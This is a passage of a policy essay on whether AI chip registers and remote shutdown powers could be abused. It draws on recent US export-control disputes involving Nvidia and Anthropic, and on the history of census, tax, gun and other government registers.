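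Plan A guards against this better than a purely national register would. Chinese inspectors would be looking for secret American clusters, and their government would have good reason to complain if they found one. The plan's research transparency would also make it hard to train hidden loyalties into a model. The AI Futures Project admits that the two governments could still collude to keep secrets from everyone else. Alexander sees a simpler way for the plan to go wrong, in which a "less-idealistic" government adopts the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and drops the requirement that companies share their research.

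### Could the abuse become permanent?

The most serious charge comes from dsj, an Effective Altruism Forum writer who claims a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. In dsj's view, anyone who ran worldwide chip controls would have enormous power, because the controls would have to be severe and chips are so important. During a period of "rapid democratic backsliding", a leader would be more likely to use that power to stay in office permanently. The result could be a permanent authoritarian society with vast suffering, which dsj thinks might be worse than human extinction. People who present a slowdown as a small delay in exchange for safety leave out this risk.

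The argument assumes that officials can't detect the dangerous uses of AI chips without also monitoring the rest. If they could, strict controls would give them much less to abuse. Shavit's verification scheme was an attempt to find a way to do this. After months of looking for one, dsj concluded that there probably isn't one, because AI chips, unlike enriched uranium, are general-purpose tools. But dsj accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules. The objection is stronger the stricter the controls are, and it barely applies to a plain list of owners.

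The claim that control would be "permanent" is weak, because past dictators have controlled newspapers, banks and armies and still lost power, and dsj does not explain why control of chips would last longer. The four abuses together suggest a possible reason. If campaigns, businesses and newspapers all depended on AI, a government could read its opponents' plans, withdraw the tools they used and keep better ones for itself. To do so, it would need monitoring, the power to shut down chips and an exemption for itself, all at the same time, as well as courts and legislators who let it happen. This is a coherent account of how a democracy could fail, but dsj does not estimate how likely it is, beyond a personal view that strict controls would probably create more risk than they removed. MIRI, whose draft treaty is among the strictest proposals, concedes that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian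 risk" but thinks the present course creates more.

### Inspectors who look for cheating

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, doubts that Plan A's inspectors would notice any of this. In a critique quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), he calls the verification system "designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". He writes that the AI Futures Project worries about companies gathering too much power, yet states have more often been behind past horrors. He thinks that network taps and the ability to shut down 90 per cent of training compute would give a state the means of repression, and that moving power from companies to governments does not solve the problem of concentrated power.

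Krier's distinction holds for three of the four abuses. Chinese inspectors would have no reason to object if BIS harassed a political donor, searched a newspaper's requests or cut off its contractor, because none of that would help the United States cheat. Some American abuses might even suit China, which could want the same freedom at home. The inspectors might well find an exempt government cluster, though, because they would be looking for hidden chips and forbidden training runs.

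The AI Futures Project replies that Krier has misread the plan. It argues that Washington can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what American officials see. Everyone could inspect the code that trains the AI systems the economy depends on. This is a good answer to the fear of secret training but a poor one to the fear of surveillance, because the newspaper could not learn from published training code who had searched its requests.

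One reader of the response noted that the government uses up political capital and may lose in court when it tries to use its existing powers over AI companies, so a standing system of taps would give it more power. Another thought that several of the supposed misrepresentations were ordinary policy disagreements. One of the plan's defenders then conceded that it involves governments in AI more than at present, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

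### Is it only audits and paperwork?

Alexander thinks warnings of dystopia don't explain how regulation would lead to it. Regulation can do harm directly, by making a product more expensive, or indirectly, by giving the state an excuse to intrude on everyone. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year. He sees no reason to expect the indirect harm, because the rules would apply to a few chip factories and very large data-centre companies. The United States already regulates the makers of addictive medicines in much the same way.

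He estimates that the plan would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to the 95th. These figures are rough, since a footnote says his own guess was 40th to 75th and a chip expert's was 20th to 95th. He also counts the open-weight ban and a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware as real drawbacks, and asks critics to name particular harms instead of calling the plan a surveillance state. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), likewise accepts that the plan has real drawbacks but objects to equating them with authoritarianism.

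Alexander is right about registration and inspection. A vindictive official could use them to harm a few companies, but not to read anyone's messages. His argument is much weaker for the rest of the plan. His list of rules leaves out the network taps. It includes the software that lets either government halt the chips, but he does not count that power separately when he adds up the losses of freedom. Few companies would have to register chips, but how governments used the taps and the software would affect everyone who used AI through those companies' data centres.

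## Has control over AI chips already been used as political leverage?

Yes, in 2025 and 2026 the US government used its power over chip exports to seek a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales, and it considered making large foreign buyers invest in the United States. Its harshest measures were against the AI company Anthropic, but these relied on procurement and export law and did not affect the chips that Anthropic's models run on. None of these cases required a register of chip owners, so they are better evidence of how officials treat companies that need their permission than of what a register would add.

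### Charging for permission to sell to China

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had limited to comply with earlier export rules. The administration relented in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for licences. President Trump told reporters he had asked for 20 per cent and Nvidia's chief executive had bargained him down. Nvidia said in its next quarterly report that officials expected the 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it.

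Two laws stood in the way of the revenue share. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court lets the government charge exporters for services, but in 1998 it struck down a harbour tax on exports because the tax rose with the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the port. A share of revenue also rises with the value of the goods. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee in connection with an export licence application.

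The government could argue that chips TSMC makes in Taiwan never leave "any State" if Nvidia ships them straight to China. That argument would not overcome the ban on licence fees, but officials could call the payment a voluntary contract. In practice, the bigger obstacle to a legal challenge was finding a plaintiff. Nvidia was the obvious one, but it preferred 85 per cent of the revenue to none. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House China committee both objected, but Congress passed no law to stop the deal. China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20, partly because the chip allegedly allowed hidden access, which left little revenue to share.

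The next charge had a firmer legal basis. In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, with 25 per cent of the sales "paid to" the United States. On 14 January 2026 he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Mondaq (2026) describes the tariff as essentially carrying out the December announcement.

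A tariff on imports can raise money from exports because the BIS rule issued the day before requires testing in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore enter the country on their way to China, and customs officers can collect the tariff when they arrive. The tariff covers two narrow ranges of speed and memory bandwidth, which closely match the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research and government use. The Commerce Secretary, whose department also decides who gets an export licence, may add exemptions.

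A challenger could argue that a tax on goods imported only to be re-exported is effectively an export tax. No court appears to have ruled on that argument or on the H20 deal. According to Mondaq, members of Congress were concerned about exporting advanced AI capabilities to China at all. That concern points to the main objection to both charges, which is that a payment to the Treasury does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell to China, and the law gives officials little reason to withhold a licence for a safe one.

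### Asking foreign buyers to invest

In March 2026 the US administration considered a draft rule that would set conditions on foreign purchases of AI chips, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, a games site's summary of a Reuters report. Buyers ordering 200,000 or more chips would have to let US export officers visit their sites, and either invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. Orders above 100,000 would need government assurances like those Saudi Arabia already gives. Even an order below 1,000 might need a licence unless the manufacturer monitored the chips and disabled the links that join them into clusters.

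The Commerce Department confirmed on X that it was working on a new framework. The draft presumably relied on BIS's ordinary power to set conditions on licences. The ban on export taxes would be harder to use against the draft's investment condition, because the buyer would spend the money on a data centre instead of paying it to the government. A law that allowed officials to demand a promise to build in Texas would be overreach, because such a promise, unlike site visits, can't help stop smuggling. The investment condition does not appear in law firms' accounts of the rule BIS issued in November, so neither Congress nor a court had to deal with it.

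The United States used chip licences to influence other countries before Trump's second term. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost none, and most of the world faced national limits. The newsletter Programmable Mutter quotes a Bloomberg report that companies in the middle tier could get higher limits by accepting American security and human rights standards. American companies that wanted blanket permission to ship abroad would have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

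The newsletter pointed out that, if advanced AI depended on these chips, Washington could supply the countries and companies it favoured and refuse the rest. It also expressed doubt that BIS had the staff or information systems to run the scheme. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The Biden rule at least set out its terms in public and applied them to whole classes of countries and companies, whereas Nvidia's 15 per cent came from a private negotiation.

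### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The strongest accusation of political punishment concerns the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). When talks broke down, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with the company. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government generally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that this was apparently the label's first public use against an American company.

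Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In both cases, it argued that the government was retaliating against it for speaking out.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed the government to "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

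The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

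Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could train its contractual limits into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage" when needed. He held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as saying that contractors must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not fit an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

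The two courts therefore disagree about why the government acted, which is the central question in a claim of retaliation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), also worries about how far the appeals court's reasoning extends. The law firm asks whether, if the mere ability to manipulate a product makes a supplier a risk, the same applies to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying its bills.

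Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, before any decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it. The same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Anthropic cannot sell to the Pentagon, and defence contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors may use it for other customers, and other federal agencies may still buy it.

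### The order against Claude Fable 5

The government next acted against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, days after the company launched its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, it switched off both models for everyone.

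Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that CNN identified Amazon as the partner that found the flaw, and that Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

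Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in specified countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to nearly all foreigners and did not explain which military uses it meant to prevent. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on "interim controls" for emerging technology.

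It is harder to say whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Claude a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release of it.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and thought its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

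The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, apparently before any court had ruled. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither Commerce nor Anthropic explained what technical changes had led to the reversal.

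At a budget hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

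Kessler also explained how BIS might use the power again. In June the president had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the scheme. A company that hears this from the head of the licensing agency may no longer see the scheme as voluntary.

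The evidence that the Fable order was political is weaker than in the Pentagon case. The government cited a safety concern, and Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners", which suggests it was not simply singling out a company it was fighting in court. The order's main fault was that Anthropic could not tell what evidence it was based on or what would satisfy the officials who sent it.

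### How foreign buyers have responded

Foreign customers lost access to the models for nearly three weeks, although most of these customers had not been accused of anything. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that the order angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. An article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust that will be hard to repair. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

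Chips are safer than models for a foreign buyer in one way. If the United States and Germany fall out, BIS can stop new deliveries and threaten to punish a company that breaks its rules, but the H100s already in Frankfurt will keep working. Remote shutdown would remove that protection. CSIS reads the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act as forbidding features that disable a chip "without due process", though the draft also ordered a study of ways to throttle chips. A German buyer might reasonably ask whether an American court would hear its case before its chips were shut down.

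CSIS compares the problem to that of the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software. It expected controls built into American chips to help European and Israeli chipmakers in the same way. BIS's November rule makes it harder for Israeli chipmakers to benefit. Factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, and Holland & Knight notes that companies based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised. A buyer who chooses a chip from another country may therefore still depend on the US government.

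Governments that need American chips have mostly tried to accommodate Washington. Saudi Arabia gives assurances, and Malaysia has offered to share its records. According to National Law Review, the November rule requires a supplier that ships without a licence to warn the data centre that BIS's control continues after delivery.

### Would a register or an off switch have made a difference?

The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the president can already take over a company through the Defense Production Act, or destroy its income by using export controls to block its models. It asks critics of the plan, "How exactly is Plan A giving them more power than they already have?" Critics instead conclude from the same record that officials would abuse any new power too. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the administration ignored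 its own voluntary scheme and chose "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

Both arguments depend on what a register or an off switch would have added to each episode.

| Episode | With a chip register | With remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of H20 sales | No change, because BIS already controlled the licences | Officials could have demanded more money after delivery |
| 25% tariff on H200-class chips | Easier to catch owners who claimed an exemption and then sent the chips abroad | As above |
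| Draft investment rule | Inspectors would have had a list of sites | Officials could have stopped the chips of a buyer who broke a promise to invest |
| Pentagon designation | A register of rentals would have shown which data centres served Anthropic | Officials could have stopped Anthropic's commercial work as well |
| Fable 5 order | No change, because Anthropic obeyed a letter | Officials would not have needed Anthropic's cooperation, but would also have stopped other work on the same chips |

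The AI Futures Project is largely right about a plain list of chip owners, because such a list would have made little difference to any of these disputes. It is also right that a government letter can sometimes work as well as an off switch. The Fable order, for example, took two models offline worldwide without any control over the hardware.

It overstates how much the government can already do inside the United States. The Fable letter applied to foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Better customer checks might have kept the models running for Americans. If the small firm in Ohio ran a published open-weight model and served only the American newspaper, BIS would have no export to license and no model company to write to. The government would have to find some other law to use against the firm or its cloud provider, whereas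 with remote shutdown it could stop the chips directly.

The Defense Production Act is closer to an equivalent power. It lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first, so the Pentagon could order computing time from the Ohio data centre and displace the small firm. But the Pentagon would need a defence purpose and a contract, and the cloud company would know about the order and could challenge it. None of the five episodes involved such an order.

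Courts may also act too late. Judge Lin suspended one of the designations within weeks, while Anthropic was still serving its other customers. If the government had been able to stop the company's chips, Anthropic might have lost most of those customers before she ruled. A lawsuit helps little when an order takes effect the same evening, as the Fable order did. Commerce lifted those controls before the case got anywhere.

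The critics' evidence also has limits. It comes from a few disputes, nearly all under one president, and an appeals court accepted the government's reasons in the most serious one. But officials repeatedly used whatever legal tool was available, such as an import tariff to tax exports or a rule about military intelligence to restrict ordinary foreign users. It would be unwise to assume they would read a shutdown law more narrowly.

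BIS, which would probably keep an American register, also could not be relied on to resist pressure from the White House. When it announced its November rule on remote access, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS, 2026).

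## What happened to official registers of other things?

The US government has repeatedly taken records that people supplied under a promise of privacy and used them for enforcement, including census returns in both world wars and tax records in 2025. Gun registers have produced fewer proven abuses than their opponents feared, and company registers have mostly caused arguments about cost and privacy. A chip register that listed only data-centre owners would resemble a company register, but logging rentals would make it more like a list of people.

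### The census in wartime

In 1910 President Taft promised Americans that the census had nothing to do with taxes, military service or law enforcement, and that answering it could harm nobody, but his promise didn't have the force of law. During the First World War officials used people's answers to find men who had not registered for the draft. A 1909 law gave businesses better protection by forbidding the Census Bureau to show their answers to outsiders. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) reports that Congress extended this protection to individuals in 1929.

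Ten years later the FBI proposed opening the returns to the intelligence agencies. The census director, William Lane Austin, organised opposition, and President Roosevelt agreed not to send the bill to Congress. After the 1940 election the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, revived the idea within days of his confirmation, and in March 1942 Congress included it in the Second War Powers Act. Section 1402 let the Commerce Secretary give any record his department held to any agency whose head asked for it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war".

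In August 1943 the Secret Service, which was investigating threats to Roosevelt, asked the Census Bureau for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The bureau supplied it within seven days. HeraldNet reports that the list covered 79 people, and that researchers found no sign of similar disclosures about Japanese Americans elsewhere. But Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the bureau had also released block-by-block figures, which named no one but showed officials where Japanese Americans lived in California and six other states.

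The bureau released business data much more routinely. Agencies made at least 31 requests in the first 96 days after Roosevelt issued the rules for section 1402. The Treasury wanted the addresses of department stores and hat shops so it could send them war bond posters. Other agencies asked for the production figures of individual factories. Companies generally accepted this as part of planning the war.

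A rule that officials must log their searches is little use if nobody checks the log. Roosevelt's rules, for example, required agencies to send the government's statistical office a copy of any request for statistical data, but the office had to remind several agencies to comply. Once disclosures became routine, agencies often went directly to census officials. Anderson and Seltzer found their evidence in the Commerce Department's files, because they could find none in the Census Bureau's archives.

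Congress let section 1402 lapse in 1947, but the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers kept seeking companies' census answers. In 1961 the Supreme Court sided with them in a case about the St. Regis Paper Company's own copies of its census forms. Congress restored businesses' protection the next year. By contrast, the government had held the names of the 79 people in Washington for over 60 years before researchers made that disclosure public.

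### Tax records and immigration enforcement

American tax law makes returns confidential but lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share some information for criminal investigations. In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could ask the IRS to check the names and addresses of immigrants against tax records. Fortune (2026) reports that the acting head of the IRS resigned over the agreement.

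That August, ICE asked for the latest addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS sent it 47,289. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains what went wrong. By law, ICE had to supply each taxpayer's address with its request, and the IRS could share the information only with officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. For 42,695 of the people, the IRS matched names and taxpayer numbers but did not compare addresses. It accepted any five- or nine-digit number as a postcode, even if the rest of the entry read "Unknown Address". The IRS sent all the results to one ICE employee.

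In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington ordered the IRS to stop sharing data unless it strictly followed the law. By then ICE had held the addresses for over three months. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using them. According to FedScoop's *Federal judge blocks ICE from using IRS taxpayer data in enforcement* (2026), the Massachusetts judge noted that the promise of privacy had encouraged noncitizens to file returns, which brought in tens of billions of dollars.

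Two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington bear on any future chip register. In February the court declined to block the agreement, because the law allows the IRS to share addresses in response to a valid request, even on a large scale. In September it upheld the November order in a separate case, because the IRS had in practice ignored the law's conditions. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the court also warned that officials could face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for deliberate violations. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that appeals judges in Boston suggested in October that the government's reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's returns.

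The IRS lost because it was careless. If ICE had supplied proper addresses and named the investigators, it might have obtained many of the same records legally. A chip register that logged rentals could have a similar exception for criminal investigations. An official who wanted to find the newspaper's contractor in Ohio could then open an investigation into the leak, complete the form correctly and get the name.

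### Does registration lead to confiscation?

American opponents of gun registers often argue that registration leads to confiscation. They reason that a government can't easily collect guns it can't find, but needs only a new law once it has a list of owners. The evidence that registers make confiscation easier is stronger than the evidence that governments will go on to confiscate guns.

Licensed American gun dealers have had to keep sales records since 1968. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) uses these records to trace guns found at crime scenes. From 1979 Congress barred ATF from spending money to centralise them, and in 1986 it also banned regulations that would create "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions or dispositions", as quoted by FindLaw.

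Gun dealers who close down must send their records to ATF. The agency held about 1.3 billion images of such records in June 2025, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). Staff can't search the images by name, but NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, describes dealers' records as a "semi-decentralized registry" of gun buyers. Software that reads scanned text could presumably make the images searchable, so owners have to trust ATF to obey the law.

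*Firearms Data* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined four of ATF's databases and found that two had at times broken the ban on centralising records. One of them stored data from closed gun dealers on a single ATF server. A third database complied with the ban but still contained over 10,000 buyers' names that ATF should have deleted after two years. ATF deleted the data after the auditors identified the problems. The audit shows that officials kept too much information, but not that they used it to take anyone's guns.

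In May 2026 ATF proposed deleting most records after 20 or 30 years. Records over 20 years old contributed to 49,920 successful traces in 2024, about 11 per cent of the total. The gun-control group Everytown opposed the change in its *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026), arguing that investigators still need the old records. ATF would keep manufacturers' and importers' acquisition records permanently, since these rarely identify the final owner and raise fewer privacy concerns. Similarly, a record of Nvidia's sales to large data-centre companies would not identify the people who use the chips.

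New Zealand banned many semi-automatic guns and bought them back before it had a full register. Parliament passed the ban in April 2019, after the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch. By February 2020 owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns, according to Newstalk ZB. The National Party, then in opposition, said the police had estimated that there were between 50,000 and 240,000, so the scheme may have dealt with all of them or only about a quarter. The police minister said the police had long warned that the country lacked adequate information about its guns, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police, but cost blowout* (2020).

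By contrast, when Britain banned most handguns in 1997, the police already had records of licensed owners' handguns, so it was much harder for an owner to keep one unnoticed. The two cases suggest that governments ban guns for reasons unrelated to registers, such as a massacre, but that a register makes a ban harder to evade.

Registers can also be abolished, as Canada's register of rifles and shotguns was in 2012. After years of complaints about its cost and its treatment of law-abiding owners, Parliament ended it and ordered the records destroyed. Quebec wanted to keep its share of the data but lost in the Supreme Court. In 2020 the federal government still banned about 1,500 models of gun, including some that had been on the abolished register. The owners of those guns were harder to find without the records.

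New Zealand tried a less drastic remedy in 2026 by keeping the register but giving it to a new regulator independent of the police. The minister responsible argued in the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026) that the police should concentrate on criminals and the regulator on helping licensed owners obey the law. The reform also narrowed what the regulator may put in the register, according to the New Zealand Government's *Better firearm laws locked and loaded* (2026). An opposition politician who owns guns called the new agency a $65 million waste in the Otago Daily Times' *So near but so far from unanimity on firearms reform*.

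The confiscation argument is weaker for large data centres than for guns. The 10,000 H100s in Ohio could draw 7 megawatts before cooling, so the government could find them through the electricity company. A register would make more difference to a university with a few servers in a basement.

Remote shutdown would strengthen the argument considerably. New Zealand had to persuade people to bring in their guns, pay them and then destroy what it collected. A government with a list of chips and a way to disable them remotely could achieve much the same effect without collecting them.

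### Drugs, banks and company owners

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. He points out that drug factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and guard against theft. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14. He admits these controls are very annoying for doctors and patients, who face extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but he does not think the rules have made the United States a surveillance state.

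He also contrasts these rules with the ban on cocaine, which led to unannounced police raids and searches of people in the street. One likely reason is that officials who regulate medicines deal mostly with companies, while those who enforce the cocaine ban have to search for individuals.

The comparison works well for chip factories and their large customers, but it leaves out the privacy risk to patients. Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug into a database that doctors across the state can consult. Police have used these databases too. In 2013 a Utah detective investigating the theft of drugs from ambulances searched the prescription records of all 480 employees of a fire department without a warrant. Two employees faced prescription-fraud charges, which courts later dismissed. Utah then changed its law to require a warrant.

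Oregon required a court order before police could search its prescription database. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that the Drug Enforcement Administration could use its own subpoenas instead, because federal law overrode the state's rule. If a chip register logged rentals, people who rent chips would, like Oregon's patients, have to trust every agency that could demand the records, as well as the agency that kept them.

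Banks report more than pharmacies do. They must tell the Treasury about large cash transactions and about suspicious transactions above certain amounts, and they may not tell a customer about a suspicious-activity report. Alexander writes that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He exaggerates, because buying lunch from an Iranian living in America is usually legal, but sanctions can apply to very small payments.

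American banks and other financial businesses, such as money-transfer companies and casinos, filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 financial year. In 2024 Republican investigators in the House said the Treasury had, after the attack on the Capitol, circulated search terms such as "Trump" and "MAGA" to banks. Such terms might help identify rioters, but they would also flag people who had only bought campaign merchandise. Customers can't easily challenge a report they don't know about. A know-your-customer rule for cloud companies would create the same problem if it required secret reports on their customers.

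The US register of company owners was short-lived by comparison. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, about 32 million mostly small companies had to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them, so that investigators could identify the people behind shell companies. The Act made unauthorised disclosure a crime. Businesses complained about the cost and loss of privacy, and several sued. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies, so only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report. No major misuse of the data had come to light, but the register had been running for little more than a year.

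Congress did not vote on that change. A government can sometimes shrink a register without a legislative vote, and a later government may be able to expand it again. Canada's decision was harder to reverse because Parliament ordered officials to destroy the records.

| Register | What did the government promise? | Did officials repurpose the data? | What made this possible? | What stopped or limited it? |
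|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census, 1942–47 | Confidential answers | Yes, for security checks and war planning | A wartime law | Congress let the law lapse |
| US tax records, 2025–26 | Confidentiality, with exceptions | Yes, for immigration enforcement | An agreement between departments and careless automated matching | Court orders |
| US gun dealers' records | No federal register | No confiscation found, but ATF kept some data illegally | Central storage and late deletion | An audit |
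| New Zealand guns | Better public safety | No clear case | – | A regulator separate from the police since 2026 |
| Canadian rifles and shotguns | Better public safety | No clear case | – | Parliament abolished the register and had the records destroyed |
| US prescription databases | Mainly medical use | Yes, for broad police searches | Easy police access | Utah's warrant rule |
| US bank reports | Use against financial crime | Disputed | Secret reports and broad search terms | Congressional scrutiny, after the event |
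| US company owners | Access for authorised users only | No major case found | – | The Treasury exempted American companies |

### Why the sample misleads

These eight registers aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often governments misuse such records. People remember the census because officials used it during the persecution of Japanese Americans. They hear much less about the American register of laboratories that hold dangerous germs, or about the inspectors who count nuclear material. Journalists and historians have little reason to write about a register that operates for decades without incident.

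The opposite bias is also possible. The Washington list of 1943 was not public until 2007, so anyone who studied the census before then would have missed it. Some registers that appear harmless may have victims who never found out why officials came to their door.

A chip register would also differ from the best-known cases in whom it lists. The census covered the whole population, so officials could pick out people by ancestry. A register of chip owners might contain a few hundred firms, most of which could afford lawyers and lobbyists. This should make mass persecution much less likely, but officials could still put pressure on a single company. One official could study the whole register in an afternoon, and many of the companies would need export licences from BIS, so they might hesitate to complain.

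### Which warning signs would a chip register share?

The clearest warning sign in these cases was that the records named people whom another part of the government wanted to find, as the census returns, tax records and prescription databases did. A basic chip register would mostly avoid this problem if it left out individuals and cloud customers. OHGOOD's proposal to log rentals would bring it back, because officials could then find a small customer through its cloud provider's records.

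Misuse was also easier when officials could obtain many records at once. The IRS checked more than a million people against its files without reviewing each case. ATF's scanned images are harder to misuse because staff can't search them by name. A chip register would be easy to copy and search, because inspectors would need to look up chips by owner, location or serial number.

Broad exceptions for war and crime helped officials as well. Such exceptions would be especially tempting in a chip register, because supporters want it for national security. The government could describe many new uses, such as finding out which data centres serve a critic of the Pentagon, as part of the original purpose.

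The last warning sign is that the agency keeping the register can't refuse to share it. The Census Bureau resisted the FBI in 1939 and gave in only after Roosevelt's administration had replaced its director and Congress had changed the law. The IRS and ICE at least had to negotiate an agreement. BIS, by contrast, already investigates and punishes companies, so its enforcement staff would not have to ask another agency for the register. BIS is also part of the Commerce Department, and section 1402 opened that department's records to the whole government in 1942. If Congress passed the same provision today, it would cover a chip register kept by BIS.

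## Would the rules spread to more chips and more people?

Whether the rules spread depends mainly on what the register is for. A government that wants to stop anyone from building AI with a particular dangerous ability will have to watch smaller and smaller owners, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. If the government only wants to trace exported chips or watch the largest developers, it can leave small owners alone. Officials might still choose to find new uses for a narrow register, as they did with tax records, but its original purpose wouldn't require them to.

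### Why a fixed aim needs a falling threshold

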